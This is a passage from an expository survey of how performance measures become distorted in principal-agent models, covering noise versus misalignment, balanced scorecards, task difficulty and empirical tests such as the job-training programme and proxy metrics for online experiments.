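The two measures are equally good for this agent, but only the noisy one improves with repeated readings. If the principal averages $n$ readings whose errors are independent, the noise variance falls to $2/n$ and the share of the first-best surplus rises to $n/(n+1)$. The share is 67 percent with two readings, 80 percent with four and 99 percent with a hundred. A hundred readings of the distorted measure leave the share at 50 percent, because every reading omits the second task. If the agent were risk-neutral, the noisy measure would yield the whole first-best surplus, while the distorted measure would still yield half. This matters in contracts between companies, where, as Gibbons notes, risk aversion may be less important than it is for individuals.

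So distortion is the more stubborn problem, though not always the larger one. Noise costs a greater share of the surplus whenever

$$\frac{r\sigma^2}{|g|^2} > \tan^2\theta.$$

When a measure is well aligned, even a little noise can reduce surplus more than the misalignment does. At a cosine of 0.95, the principal loses about a tenth of the first-best surplus to misalignment, and noise causes a larger loss once $r\sigma^2$ exceeds 11 percent of $|g|^2$. At a cosine of 0.5, $r\sigma^2$ would have to be more than three times $|g|^2$. In the example with two tasks, raising the noise variance from 2 to 6 cuts the aligned measure's share of the first-best surplus to a quarter, and the principal should then pay on the measure that ignores one of the tasks.

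Averaging also requires errors that differ from one reading to the next. Suppose a warehouse worker's bonus depends on the share price of a large company. The share price may be well aligned with what the owners want, but one worker's effort hardly moves it, so $|g|$ is tiny and $r\sigma^2/|g|^2$ is very large. Averaging repeated readings from the same day would not help, because the company has only one share price and each reading would contain the same error.

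Adding a different measure can remedy distortion. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) extended the squared cosine to several measures used together. A balanced scorecard is a set of financial and other measures that managers choose to reflect a firm's strategy. Budde calls a scorecard balanced if the agent can't change one measure without also changing another measure or true value. If a scorecard is balanced in this sense, and no measure's responses can be calculated from the others' responses, a contract with a suitable piece rate for each measure brings a risk-neutral agent to the first-best.

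Suppose the firm can also measure the hours the salesperson spends discounting. This measure has gradient $(0, 1)$ and is useless by itself because its cosine with profit is zero. But the firm can pay a commission of two thirds of revenue and deduct 267 dollars for each hour of discounting. An hour of searching then earns the salesperson 200 dollars, its exact value in profit, and an hour of discounting earns nothing. The firm would recover the 64 percent of the surplus that it lost by paying on revenue alone. Budde also proved that such a scorecard needs every one of its measures to reach the first-best, so a contract falls short if a court cannot verify one of them.

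### When a strong incentive does harm

At the best piece rate, a distorted measure is weak but not harmful, because the principal could always set the rate to zero. A principal who sets the rate too high can do worse than by offering no incentive at all. Without noise, the surplus is

$$b\,(f \cdot g) - \tfrac12 b^2|g|^2,$$

which rises until $b^*$, returns to zero at $2b^*$ and is negative beyond that. Noise lowers $b^*$, but the surplus still reaches zero at twice the best rate.

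Let $f = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 3)$. Only the first task is valuable, but the measure responds three times as strongly to the second. The best piece rate is 0.1.

| Piece rate | Effort on each task | Measure | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
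| 1 | 1 and 3 | 10 | 1 | 5 | −4 |

True value rises all the way down the table. At a piece rate of 1, it is ten times its level at the best rate. The agent does the first-best amount of the valuable task but also puts 3 units of effort, at a cost of 4.5, into a task that nobody wants. A principal who looked only at true value would think the incentive was working.

The principal nevertheless pays for the waste. An agent who expects an effort cost of 5 will not take the job for less than 5, and the principal gets 1 in return. If the principal pays no salary and cannot charge the agent a fee for the job, the agent collects 10 for the measured performance and the principal is 9 worse off.

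How easily a principal makes this mistake depends on the kind of distortion. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy distinguish two kinds. In the first, the measure omits a valuable task. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric, for example, paid a piece rate that rewarded the quantity of parts but not their quality. In the second, employees can raise the measure by gaming it, which adds nothing to the firm's value. This happened at the banks Washington Mutual and Wells Fargo. Washington Mutual rewarded mortgage brokers for lending to virtually anyone who applied.

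These two distortions can have the same cosine. With $f = (1, 1)$ and $g = (1, 0)$, the measure omits a task, and with $f = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 1)$, it includes a worthless one. The angle is 45 degrees in both cases, and at the best piece rate the principal gets half the first-best surplus. If the principal instead pays a dollar for each unit of the measure, that is the best rate in the first case but twice the best rate in the second, where the surplus falls to zero. The cosine determines what share of the first-best surplus the principal can get at the best piece rate, but at a badly chosen rate the result also depends on the length of $g$. If the principal first rescales the measure so that $|g| = |f|$, a piece rate of 1 makes the surplus negative whenever the cosine is below one half (an angle of more than 60 degrees).

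True value falls only if $f \cdot g$ is negative. If each hour of discounting lost the firm 200 dollars of profit, the gradient of profit would be $(2, -2)$ and its dot product with that of revenue would be $6 - 8 = -2$. A commission of 10 percent would then lead to 0.3 hours of searching, which adds 60 dollars of profit, and 0.4 hours of discounting, which loses 80. The firm would be 20 dollars poorer, and any other commission would also lower its profit. The Wells Fargo case is probably an example of negative $f \cdot g$, since the sham accounts led to penalties and damaged the bank's reputation as well as wasting its employees' time.

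### Precise measures that receive little weight

In the older theory of risk, a measure with a high signal-to-noise ratio should strongly influence pay. But employers often attach little pay to things they can count almost perfectly, such as hours at a desk or the number of calls answered. Kaarbøe and Olsen report that Baker's 2002 article explains this by distortion. Let $f = (1, 0)$ and compare two measures of length 1. One has no noise and a gradient of $(0.28, 0.96)$, so it responds mainly to the worthless task. The other is perfectly aligned but noisy, with $r\sigma^2 = 1$. A principal using the precise measure would set a piece rate of 0.28 and get 8 percent of the first-best surplus. With the noisy measure, the best rate is 0.5 and the principal gets 50 percent.

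If precise measures also tend to be narrow, piece rates could be lowest where there is least noise, which might explain some of the mixed evidence that Prendergast collected. The same reasoning applies to whether to pay for inputs or outputs, another topic that Kaarbøe and Olsen list among Baker's applications. Hours worked and profits earned are both performance measures in the model. Hours usually have less noise and profits usually have a smaller angle to true value, so the choice depends on whether noise or misalignment does more harm in the job at hand.

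### Measures that degrade when someone rewards them

Baker's other puzzle is why a measure that seems informative becomes less so once pay depends on it. Kaarbøe and Olsen give the example of a school system that runs standardised tests but does not use the scores to motivate its teachers. The scores appear to contain useful information about teaching, but tying pay to them would encourage the drilling that Holmström and Milgrom described.

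This case can be represented by a gradient of $(1, 0)$ for true value and $(1, 3)$ for the measure, with good teaching as the first task and drilling as the second. Suppose a teacher does one unit of good teaching out of professional pride and no drilling. The score and true value are both 1, and if other teachers differ only in how well they teach, the scores rank them correctly. The school then introduces a piece rate of 0.2, which adds 0.2 units of teaching and 0.6 of drilling. The score triples to 3, while true value rises only to 1.2. A one-point difference between teachers used to mean a difference of one unit in value, but each point added by the reward comes with only a tenth of a unit. The measure's gradient has not changed, but the teacher now moves along it, whereas the earlier differences all came from teaching, the task on which score and value agree. Because no one drilled before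 the reward, an analyst could not have seen the effect of drilling in the old scores.

Withholding the bonus may not stop a teacher from drilling students for the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that a school's administrators can take good scores as a sign of talent, which can lead to higher pay later or a better choice of classes. The teacher then has a reason to drill even though no contract mentions the test. In their two-period model, the agent responds to the sum of these career incentives and the piece rate. They also consider an employer who could promote whoever seems most talented on all the evidence. The employer may do better to commit to a bureaucratic rule, promoting on verifiable results alone, if using the other evidence would lead agents to put effort into tasks of little value. Under this rule, the less talented candidate sometimes gets the job.

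When career incentives already push the agent in one direction, a distorted measure can be better than an aligned one. Let $f = (1, 1)$, with quantity first and quality second, and suppose that the agent is risk-neutral and would put 0.8 into quality and nothing into quantity out of concern for reputation alone. A piece rate of 1 on a measure of quantity alone, $(1, 0)$, brings the agent's efforts to $(1, 0.8)$ and the surplus to 98 percent of the first-best. With the perfectly aligned measure, $(1, 1)$, the best piece rate is 0.6, which leads to efforts of $(0.6, 1.4)$, too little quantity and too much quality, and a surplus of 84 percent. The measure with a cosine of 0.71 does better than the measure with a cosine of 1 because the contract needs to supply only the incentives that the agent's other motives leave out.

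## When the cosine gives the wrong ranking

A measure with a low cosine can also outperform one with a high cosine when some tasks are harder than others. The basic cosine compares what a unit of effort adds to the measure with what it adds to true value, but doesn't account for how hard each task is for the agent.

Suppose a salesperson finds new customers and looks after existing ones. A unit of effort on either task adds one unit of profit, so $f = (1, 1)$, but finding new customers is four times as hard, and effort costs $\tfrac12(4a_1^2 + a_2^2)$. First-best effort is 0.25 units on new customers and 1 on existing ones. The firm has an indicator for each task, say new accounts and renewals. Each rises by one per unit of effort on its task, plus independent noise with variance 1. The firm pays on a single score, a weighted sum of the two indicators with weights it chooses. The table gives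 the share of the first-best surplus that the firm obtains with the best piece rate for each score.

| Weights on new and existing customers | Cosine with profit | Share if the agent is risk-neutral | Share if $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 100% | 38% |
| 1 and 0 | 0.71 | 20% | 4% |
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 and 5 | 0.92 | 93% | 44% |

The two scores that each leave out one task have the same cosine, but one is worth four times as much as the other, even when noise does no harm. When the agent is risk-averse, the score that leaves out new customers does slightly better than the perfectly aligned one.

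### Why the best measure favours easy tasks

Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, showed that, in general, the best measure tilts towards the tasks that the agent finds easy. An earlier version, *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics* (2006), contains the proofs. It compares measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, $|g|^2/\sigma^2$, and lets the principal set the best piece rate for each. The agent, the costs of effort and true value stay the same. All four scores in the table have a ratio of 1, because changing the weights on equally noisy indicators changes $|g|^2$ and $\sigma^2$ in proportion. The comparison would not apply to a firm whose indicator for the easy task was much noisier than its indicator for the hard one.

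If the cost of task $i$ is $\tfrac12 k_i a_i^2$ and $S$ is the common signal-to-noise ratio, the best measure responds to each task in proportion to

$$\frac{f_i}{1 + r k_i/S}.$$

In the example, this gives $1/5$ for new customers and $1/2$ for existing ones, which is why the weights are 2 and 5. The tilt disappears if the agent is risk-neutral and grows with risk aversion and noise.

When the agent is risk-averse, moving some of the measure's sensitivity to the easy task gives the firm more effort per unit of risk, but a worse division of effort. This is because a given piece rate exposes the agent to the same risk wherever the sensitivity lies, and it draws more effort out of an easy task than a hard one. A risk-averse agent also works under weaker incentives, but that is no reason to stress the hard tasks, because an aligned measure at a low piece rate reduces effort on every task by the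 same proportion.

The tilt can be large. Suppose a unit of the first task adds nine times as much value as a unit of the second but costs a hundred times as much, and $r/S = 1$. The best measure then responds more than five times as strongly to the second task as to the first, and its gradient is about 74 degrees from the gradient of true value.

Schnedler proved that an aligned measure is best for every possible $f$ only if all tasks are equally difficult and don't interact. It may still be best for a particular $f$ by coincidence, for example when only one task has any value and the tasks don't interact.

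Economists who assumed equal costs could defend the assumption on the grounds that the units of effort are arbitrary. If finding customers is four times as hard, measuring that effort in half-units makes the cost $\tfrac12(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$ again. This rescaling corrects the cosine. In the new units, the gradient of profit is $(\tfrac12, 1)$, the score for existing customers is still $(0, 1)$ and the score for new customers is $(\tfrac12, 0)$. The squared cosines are now 0.8 and 0.2, which are the shares in the table. But the rescaling also changes the signal-to-noise ratios. The aligned score becomes $(\tfrac12, 1)$ with a noise variance of 2, so its ratio falls from 1 to 0.625, while the ratio for existing customers stays at 1.

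An aligned measure does worse in this comparison because the comparison holds the wrong quantity fixed, the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio. Schnedler showed that aligned measures are again the best among measures with the same cost-adjusted ratio (in the example, the ratio in the new units). This ratio can be difficult to calculate in practice, because the agent may be the only one who knows which tasks are hard, and an agent whose pay depends on the answer has reason to misreport it.

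### Budde's index for tasks that interact

Changing units is not enough when one task affects the cost of another. A mechanic who keeps the tools in order finds repairs easier, and a mechanic who has spent all day on repairs may find everything else harder. Budde allowed for both effects by writing the cost of effort as $\tfrac12\, a \cdot Ka$, where $K$ is a square matrix. The diagonal entries of $K$ give the difficulty of each task, and the other entries give how much effort on one task raises or lowers the cost of another. If $K$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the cost is $\tfrac12|a|^2$, as in the basic model.

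An agent on a piece rate works until the extra pay from each task equals its extra cost, $bg = Ka$, which gives

$$a = bK^{-1}g.$$

The inverse matrix $K^{-1}$ turns a list of rewards into the efforts that they produce. The first-best efforts are $K^{-1}f$, by the same argument. The surplus from a risk-neutral agent is then $b\,(f \cdot K^{-1}g) - \tfrac12 b^2\,(g \cdot K^{-1}g)$. Taking its largest value and dividing by the first-best surplus, $\tfrac12 f \cdot K^{-1}f$, gives the generalised index:

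$$\frac{(f \cdot K^{-1}g)^2}{(g \cdot K^{-1}g)\,(f \cdot K^{-1}f)}.$$

Budde's printed formula has $K$ in place of $K^{-1}$ in the last factor, but the worked example is correct only with the inverse.

In that example only the first task has value, $f = (1, 0)$, and a distorted measure rewards both tasks equally, $g = (1, 1)$. The mechanic can serve as an illustration, with repairs as the first task and tidying as the second. Effort costs $a_1^2 + a_2^2 - a_1a_2$, so each task makes the other cheaper, and

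$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first-best efforts are $K^{-1}f = (\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$. Even an employer who cares only about repairs wants some tidying. The distorted measure produces equal efforts, in proportion to $K^{-1}g = (1, 1)$. The ordinary squared cosine between $f$ and $g$ is $\tfrac12$. The generalised index is

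$$\frac{1^2}{2 \times \tfrac23} = \frac34,$$

so the distorted measure forfeits a quarter of the first-best surplus, where the ordinary cosine implies a loss of half.

Now add noise, with a variance of 1 for an aligned measure, $(1, 0)$, and 2 for the distorted one. Both have an ordinary signal-to-noise ratio of 1. The risk cost adds $r\sigma^2$ to the denominator of the surplus, as it did in the basic model, and the two measures yield

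$$\text{aligned: } \frac{2}{6 + 9r}, \qquad \text{distorted: } \frac{1}{4 + 4r}.$$

At $r = 0$ the surplus is $\tfrac13$ under the aligned measure and $\tfrac14$ under the distorted one. Both are $\tfrac1{12}$ at $r = 2$. For any more risk-averse agent the distorted measure is better, because its cost-adjusted signal-to-noise ratio, $g \cdot K^{-1}g/\sigma^2$, is 1, compared with $\tfrac23$ for the aligned measure. At $r = 2$ a measure that responds to the two tasks in the proportion 5 to 2 would give a surplus about 14 percent higher than either.

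Budde describes the index as the squared cosine of the angle between the first-best efforts and the efforts that the contract produces. This is correct only if cost defines length, so that the squared length of an effort vector $a$ is $a \cdot Ka$. The squared cosine between $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ and $(1, 1)$ is then 0.75, whereas with ordinary Euclidean length it is 0.9. The cost-based length is appropriate here because the surplus lost is half the squared distance, measured in this way, between the agent's efforts and the best ones.

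Budde also showed that one can always redefine the tasks to be equally costly and independent, which makes the ordinary cosine correct. But in the example, one redefined task is proportional to tidying minus repairs, which no employer would recognise as part of a job.

### An angle between behaviours

Zero distortion doesn't depend on units or costs. If $g$ is a multiple of $f$, then the efforts $K^{-1}g$ are a multiple of $K^{-1}f$ whatever $K$ is. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, proved that agents with different abilities also divide their effort as they would at the first-best only if the measure is aligned.

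Any other angle between two gradients depends partly on how someone chose to describe the actions. Counting a task in minutes instead of hours changes the angle, though nobody behaves differently. The principal cares about how far the agent's behaviour under the measure departs from the best behaviour, on a scale set by the cost of effort. The ranking of measures therefore also depends on the agent. The renewals score was worth four times as much as the new-accounts score, but the ranking would reverse for a salesperson who found looking after existing customers the harder task by the same factor. Thiele concludes that a firm may have good reason to give two people in identical jobs different contracts.

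How hard each action is can even determine whether an incentive is worth having. With the deeper discounts in the earlier sales example, the gradients of profit and revenue were $(2, -1.5)$ and $(3, 4)$. Their dot product was zero, so a commission achieved nothing. If offering discounts is four times as hard as searching for customers, the relevant product is $6 - 6/4 = 4.5$, and a modest commission is worthwhile. If searching is four times as hard, the product is $6/4 - 6 = -4.5$, and any commission lowers profit. Anyone computing a cosine therefore has to decide first how much effort a step of a given size takes, which is harder still for the parameters of a neural network.

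### Career incentives that pull the other way

The cosine can also give the wrong ranking when the agent has motives besides the contract. In the earlier example with quantity and quality, concern for reputation made a distorted measure better than an aligned one. Kaarbøe and Olsen worked out when this happens in their two-period model, where nobody knows the agent's talent at the start. If career incentives alone would produce efforts $c$, the relevant angle is between $g$ and $f - c$, the gap those incentives leave. In the example the gap is $(1, 1) - (0, 0.8) = (1, 0.2)$, which lies 11 degrees from the measure of quantity alone and 34 degrees from the perfectly aligned measure.

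Career incentives do not always have this effect. If the employer judges talent only from true value and the measure used for pay, better alignment always raises total surplus in the model, as long as the best incentives are not negative. The career incentive from true value points along $f$, so it does not change the direction of the gap, and the piece rate can offset the career incentive from the measure. The result changes when the employer also sees a sign of talent that no court could verify, such as an impression of the quality of the work, and that sign is not aligned with true value.

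Some distortion is then always better than none. The agent has no later job to work towards in the second period, so the aligned measure is best there. But a small tilt away from alignment loses little in that period, because the loss grows with the square of the angle, while the first-period gain grows in proportion to the angle. The best measure for both periods is therefore a compromise. Kaarbøe and Olsen derived this for a risk-neutral agent with equally demanding tasks, whose contract the parties can renegotiate after the first period. They doubted that any firm could fine-tune a measure to strike the exact balance.

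### Managers who care more about what is hard to measure

A firm can also choose an agent who suits its measures. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) and *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) develop this idea for chief executives. In their shared model, a manager divides a fixed budget between profit and social or environmental impact. As in Baker's 1992 model, the manager privately learns how much each activity would add to true value and to its measure. The firm pays a separate piece rate on each measure. The firm and the manager each have a preferred division of the budget, and each incurs a loss that grows with the square of the distance between the actual division and the preferred one.

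Profit is the better measured of the two, so the firm pays more for it, and the manager then spends too little on impact. Raising the piece rate on impact would encourage the manager to improve the impact figures instead of impact itself. The firm does better to hire someone who personally favours impact more than the firm does. If all four marginal responses vary equally (a standard deviation of 1), the best manager's preferred share for impact exceeds the firm's by

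$$\frac{\rho_{\text{profit}} - \rho_{\text{impact}}}{3c + k},$$

where each $\rho$ is the correlation between an activity's marginal effects on its measure and on true value, and $c$ and $k$ set the costs to the manager and the firm of departing from their preferred divisions.

Suppose the correlations are 0.9 for profit and 0.1 for impact, with $c = k = 1$. A manager who shares the firm's preferences gets piece rates of 0.32 on profit and 0.18 on impact, and on average spends 13 percentage points less of the budget on impact than the firm would like. The best manager wants to spend 20 points more on impact than the firm does. With this manager, the firm can raise the rate on profit to 0.35 and cut the rate on impact to 0.15, and the average division of the budget is exactly what the firm wants. The improvement is modest, since performance pay captures 33 percent of what the firm could gain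 from the manager's information, compared with 30 percent for the manager who shares its preferences.

In this model, lopsided pay causes the distortion, and the manager's bias offsets it. The bias is useless if the firm measures both activities equally well, if the measures are perfect or pure noise, or if the manager has no private information about what the activities would produce. The model also assumes that the manager is indifferent to risk, that the firm can tell what candidates privately favour, and that it cannot split the decision between two people.

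Chaigneau and colleagues use the result to explain why companies that profess a social purpose still tie most executive pay to the share price, which critics take as a sign of insincerity. The pay pattern alone can't show whether the critics are right, because an insincere company would pay in the same way. A better test is the prediction that companies with the poorest measures of impact will hire the managers who care most about it.

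## Estimating distortion in organisations

The models assume that someone knows how each action the agent can take affects the measure and true value. A firm's accounts show only how closely revenue and profit have moved together, whatever the cause. To estimate distortion, an analyst needs cases where someone's actions changed, and needs to know how the change affected both the measure and true value.

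### A good predictor with the wrong response

Heart-attack survivors often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned only those whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed to a drug or a placebo. In the main results, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

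Irregular heartbeat counts predicted well which untreated patients were in danger, plausibly because damaged heart muscle causes both the irregular beats and death. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats without repairing the damage, and evidently added a danger of their own. Giving the drugs improved the measure and worsened true value, so the two marginal responses had opposite signs. Doctors could not have discovered this by counting heartbeats more accurately or by studying more untreated patients.

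### Before and after a reward

A firm can rarely assign its managers' actions at random. *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) proposes a test that relies on a change in pay instead. An analyst estimates the association between a measure and the organisation's goal before and after the organisation starts rewarding the measure. If the association weakens, the measure is distorted, because the reward has led people to raise it in ways they had no reason to use before.

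The test works only if people differ in how they respond. If every teacher responds identically to a bonus for test scores, the scores still rank the teachers perfectly and the test detects no distortion. Suppose instead that drilling raises scores in some classes but not in others. Before the bonus, two teachers do 1 unit of good teaching, two do 3, and nobody drills. With a piece rate of 0.5, every teacher does half a unit more good teaching, and those in classes where drilling works also do one unit of drilling, which raises their scores by 2 points.

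| Teaching before the bonus | Does drilling work? | Score before | Score after | Value after, if drilling is useless | Value after, if drilling does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | No | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Before the bonus, the correlation and covariance between score and value were both 1. If drilling is useless, the correlation falls to 0.71 and the covariance stays at 1. If each unit of drilling destroys a unit of value, the correlation falls to 0.32 and the covariance to 0.5. Sloof and van Praag (2008), in *The Degradation of Distorted Performance Measures*, give the general rule in Courty and Marschke's model: a fall in covariance is evidence of gaming, provided that overall incentives have not weakened. This test can miss gaming that wastes only the teacher's time, as it does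 when drilling is useless.

Courty and Marschke studied the Job Training Partnership Act, a US programme in which more than 600 local centres trained people for work and could earn extra funds by meeting performance standards. In 1990 officials replaced measures of employment and pay on the day a trainee left the programme with measures taken about three months later. Courty and Marschke compared how closely the new measures were associated with the programme's goal before and after the change. In a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), they report some evidence that the association weakened, though Sloof and van Praag call this evidence weak.

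The same chapter describes more direct evidence of gaming. Under the original rules, a centre could wait up to 90 days after training ended before reporting whether a trainee had a job. By choosing the day, centres raised their reported employment rate from 47 to 58.3 percent. Trainees' earnings gains were smaller at the centres that did this most, which suggests the practice took staff time away from training.

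The programme also shows that distortion is hard to recognise by intuition. Officials stopped rewarding centres for keeping costs low because they believed the reward discouraged longer training. Centres then offered more classroom vocational training, the longest and most expensive of the main kinds, and earnings gains fell because it was also the least effective. The cost measure had apparently been better aligned than officials thought, although it may also have led centres to skimp on individual courses.

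### What can look like distortion

The correlation between a measure and the goal can weaken after the measure is rewarded even if nobody changes their behaviour. Courty and Marschke's test assumes that the noise in the measure and the goal behaves the same way before and after the reward is introduced. If the business cycle moves both, a calmer economy will lower their correlation. A firm may also adopt a measure because it has recently tracked the share price unusually closely, and the correlation is then likely to fall back towards its normal level, an example of regression to the mean.

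Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, addressed both problems by studying Economic Value Added, a company's operating profit after tax minus a charge for the capital it uses. They identified 67 companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had begun tying their top executives' pay to changes in this measure, mostly in the mid-1990s. They used each company's return to shareholders, relative to other companies' returns, to represent true value.

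Sloof and van Praag matched 34 adopters with non-adopters by industry and size. Among the adopters, the average correlation between the measure and shareholder returns fell from 0.30 in the eight years before adoption to 0.07 in the eight years after. Among the non-adopters, it rose from 0.01 to 0.10. But the adopters had started with a much higher correlation, as one would expect if firms choose measures that happen to have performed well. Sloof and van Praag therefore also compared 31 adopters with companies that had started at about the same level. The correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.01 among these adopters and from 0.24 to 0.17 among the others. This comparison halves the estimated effect of adoption, from a drop of 0.32 to one of 0.16. With ten years on each side instead of eight, the estimated drop was 0.09, which could be due to chance. Distortion probably explains some, but not all,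 of the decline.

The evidence that executives gamed the measure is weaker. In the comparison by industry and size, the covariance fell from 1.7 to 0.9 among adopters, a drop that chance could explain, and rose from 1.0 to 4.3 among the other companies. The case for gaming therefore depends on assuming that the adopters' covariance would otherwise have risen just as steeply. Executives could plausibly have gamed the measure by shifting profits between years or rejecting investments that pay off slowly, but Sloof and van Praag did not observe either. They also point out that Economic Value Added may be less distorted than the alternatives. The test can't show whether it is, because the size of the drop depends on the strength of the reward as well as on the angle between the measure and true value.

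### Comparing effects across many interventions

An analyst who can estimate the effects of many different actions on both the measure and true value does not need to infer distortion from a change in pay. The job-training programme is an unusually clear case because researchers ran a randomised experiment at 16 of its centres. Enrolling a person adds that person's later employment and wages to the centre's measured performance, but adds to true value only the difference that the training makes. Enrolling someone who would have found a good job anyway therefore raises measured performance without raising true value.

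Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, divided the adults in the experiment into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and recent work. For each group, they compared the average performance measure with the programme's effect on earnings and employment over 18 or 30 months. The measures did not predict the effects, and in some cases the groups that scored best gained least. The 16 centres had volunteered, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive for the rest of the programme.

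Critics had feared that centres would pick the most employable applicants (cream skimming) at the expense of those who needed training more. Heckman and colleagues found little evidence that this made the programme less effective. In a second analysis, they assumed that training did not change how people ranked by earnings. Under that assumption, the gain was about 800 dollars for most women, whether they earned a little or a lot, and zero for the lowest fifth, who had no earnings with or without training. In terms of Baker's 1992 model, the marginal responses were almost uncorrelated across applicants. Rewarding the measure could still encourage centres to work harder, but it couldn't direct them to the applicants who would benefit most.

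The correlation between effects has a simple relationship to the cosine in Baker's later model. Suppose that intervention $i$ changes people's actions by the vector $a_i$. It then changes the measure by $g \cdot a_i$ and true value by $f \cdot a_i$. If the changes average zero across interventions and have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the correlation between the two effects is

$$\frac{f \cdot \Sigma g}{\sqrt{(f \cdot \Sigma f)(g \cdot \Sigma g)}}.$$

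This correlation equals the cosine of the angle between $f$ and $g$ if the interventions vary every action equally and independently. In the sales example, where the cosine was 0.6, experiments that varied searching for customers twice as much as discounting would give a correlation of 0.83. If no experiment had varied discounting, the correlation would be 1, and revenue would appear to be a perfect measure of profit.

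The square of this expression is Budde's generalised index with $\Sigma$ replacing $K^{-1}$, where $K^{-1}$ is the matrix that turns rewards into efforts. The correlation therefore measures distortion correctly when past interventions varied actions in the same pattern as an agent's response to rewards. There is no general reason to expect this, since the agent will favour whatever is easiest and past experimenters may have varied actions for other reasons.

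### Teachers and what tests leave out

Teachers are a natural case because each can be treated as a separate intervention in pupils' lives. Jackson (2018), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, estimated ninth-grade teachers' effects on pupils (usually aged 14 or 15), looking at both test scores and behaviour, as measured by absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils had to repeat the year. The two effects were only weakly correlated, so many teachers who raised scores did little for behaviour, and vice versa. Teachers' effects on behaviour also predicted larger changes in high-school completion and other later outcomes than their effects on scores did.

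In *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, a summary for a general audience in Education Next, Jackson puts the difference at a factor of ten for longer-term success in high school, including graduating on time and taking the SAT, a college admissions test. An earlier version, Jackson (2016), reports that using both kinds of measure more than doubles the predictable variation in teachers' effects on these outcomes, compared with using test scores alone.

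These results support adding a measure, consistent with Budde's analysis of scorecards, but they don't show that schools should pay teachers for better behaviour records. Jackson's estimates describe what teachers did under the incentives they had at the time. Teachers set course grades and have some influence over suspensions, so if their bonuses depended on these records, they could raise grades and reduce suspensions without helping students.

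### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Online companies can compare effects on a much larger scale. A company may show a new version of its website to a random half of its users and the old version to the rest, and repeat this for hundreds of proposed changes. It might care whether people still use the service a year later, but want to decide on each change within two weeks. It therefore looks for a proxy metric, a short-term quantity, such as clicks, whose response to a change predicts the change's effect on long-term use.

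The correlation between estimated effects on clicks and on long-term use across past experiments can mislead, because the company usually estimates both effects on the same people. Suppose the company ran a thousand experiments in which the two versions were identical. By chance, the group that saw the "new" version would sometimes contain more enthusiastic users, who click more and stay longer. The new version would then appear to raise both quantities, and in other experiments it would appear to lower both. The estimated effects would be correlated even though every true effect was zero.

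With $n$ users in each group, the covariance of the estimated effects is, on average,

$$\text{covariance of true effects} + \frac{2\omega}{n},$$

where $\omega$ is the covariance between the two quantities across users. Running more experiments of the same size doesn't reduce the second term. Suppose that the true effects on clicks and on long-term use each have variance 1, and a correlation of −0.2, and that the chance errors each have variance 4 and a correlation of 0.7. The covariance of the estimated effects is then $-0.2 + 2.8 = 2.6$ and each has variance 5, so the correlation is 0.52. The company would adopt clicks as a proxy even though changes that raise clicks tend to reduce long-term use.

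The company can correct this because it has records of how clicks and long-term use vary from user to user. It can use them to calculate the variances and covariance of the chance errors and subtract these, which recovers the correlation of −0.2 in the example. It can also split the users at random and estimate the effect on clicks from one half and the effect on long-term use from the other, so that the errors are independent. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut and colleagues, 2024) develops estimators for this problem, which is worst when true effects are small compared with the differences between users. Its main analysis assumes that the covariance across users is the same in every experiment. The paper also suggests a test of whether a change affects the long-term outcome other than through the proxies, in which case the proxies alone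 can't predict its full effect.

Tripuraneni and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, also remove the noise from past effects, and then combine several short-term quantities into one proxy. They treat this as building an investment portfolio, in which each component carries some information about long-term value and some noise. The best combination depends on the size of the experiment. A large experiment averages away much of the noise, so the company can use a noisy proxy that follows the long-term outcome closely. In a small experiment, a steadier but less closely aligned proxy may lead to better decisions. Baker's later model has the same trade-off between distortion and noise, although here the company uses the proxy to make decisions and may not pay anyone for raising it.

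### Whether firms' pay reflects noise and distortion

Firms' choices provide indirect evidence about the two problems. Besides the studies of executives and sharecroppers, Prendergast collected five on franchising. A franchisee keeps much of an outlet's profit, whereas the manager of a company-owned outlet usually has weaker incentives. The theory of noise therefore predicts less franchising where risk is greater. Three studies found more franchising there, and two found no relationship.

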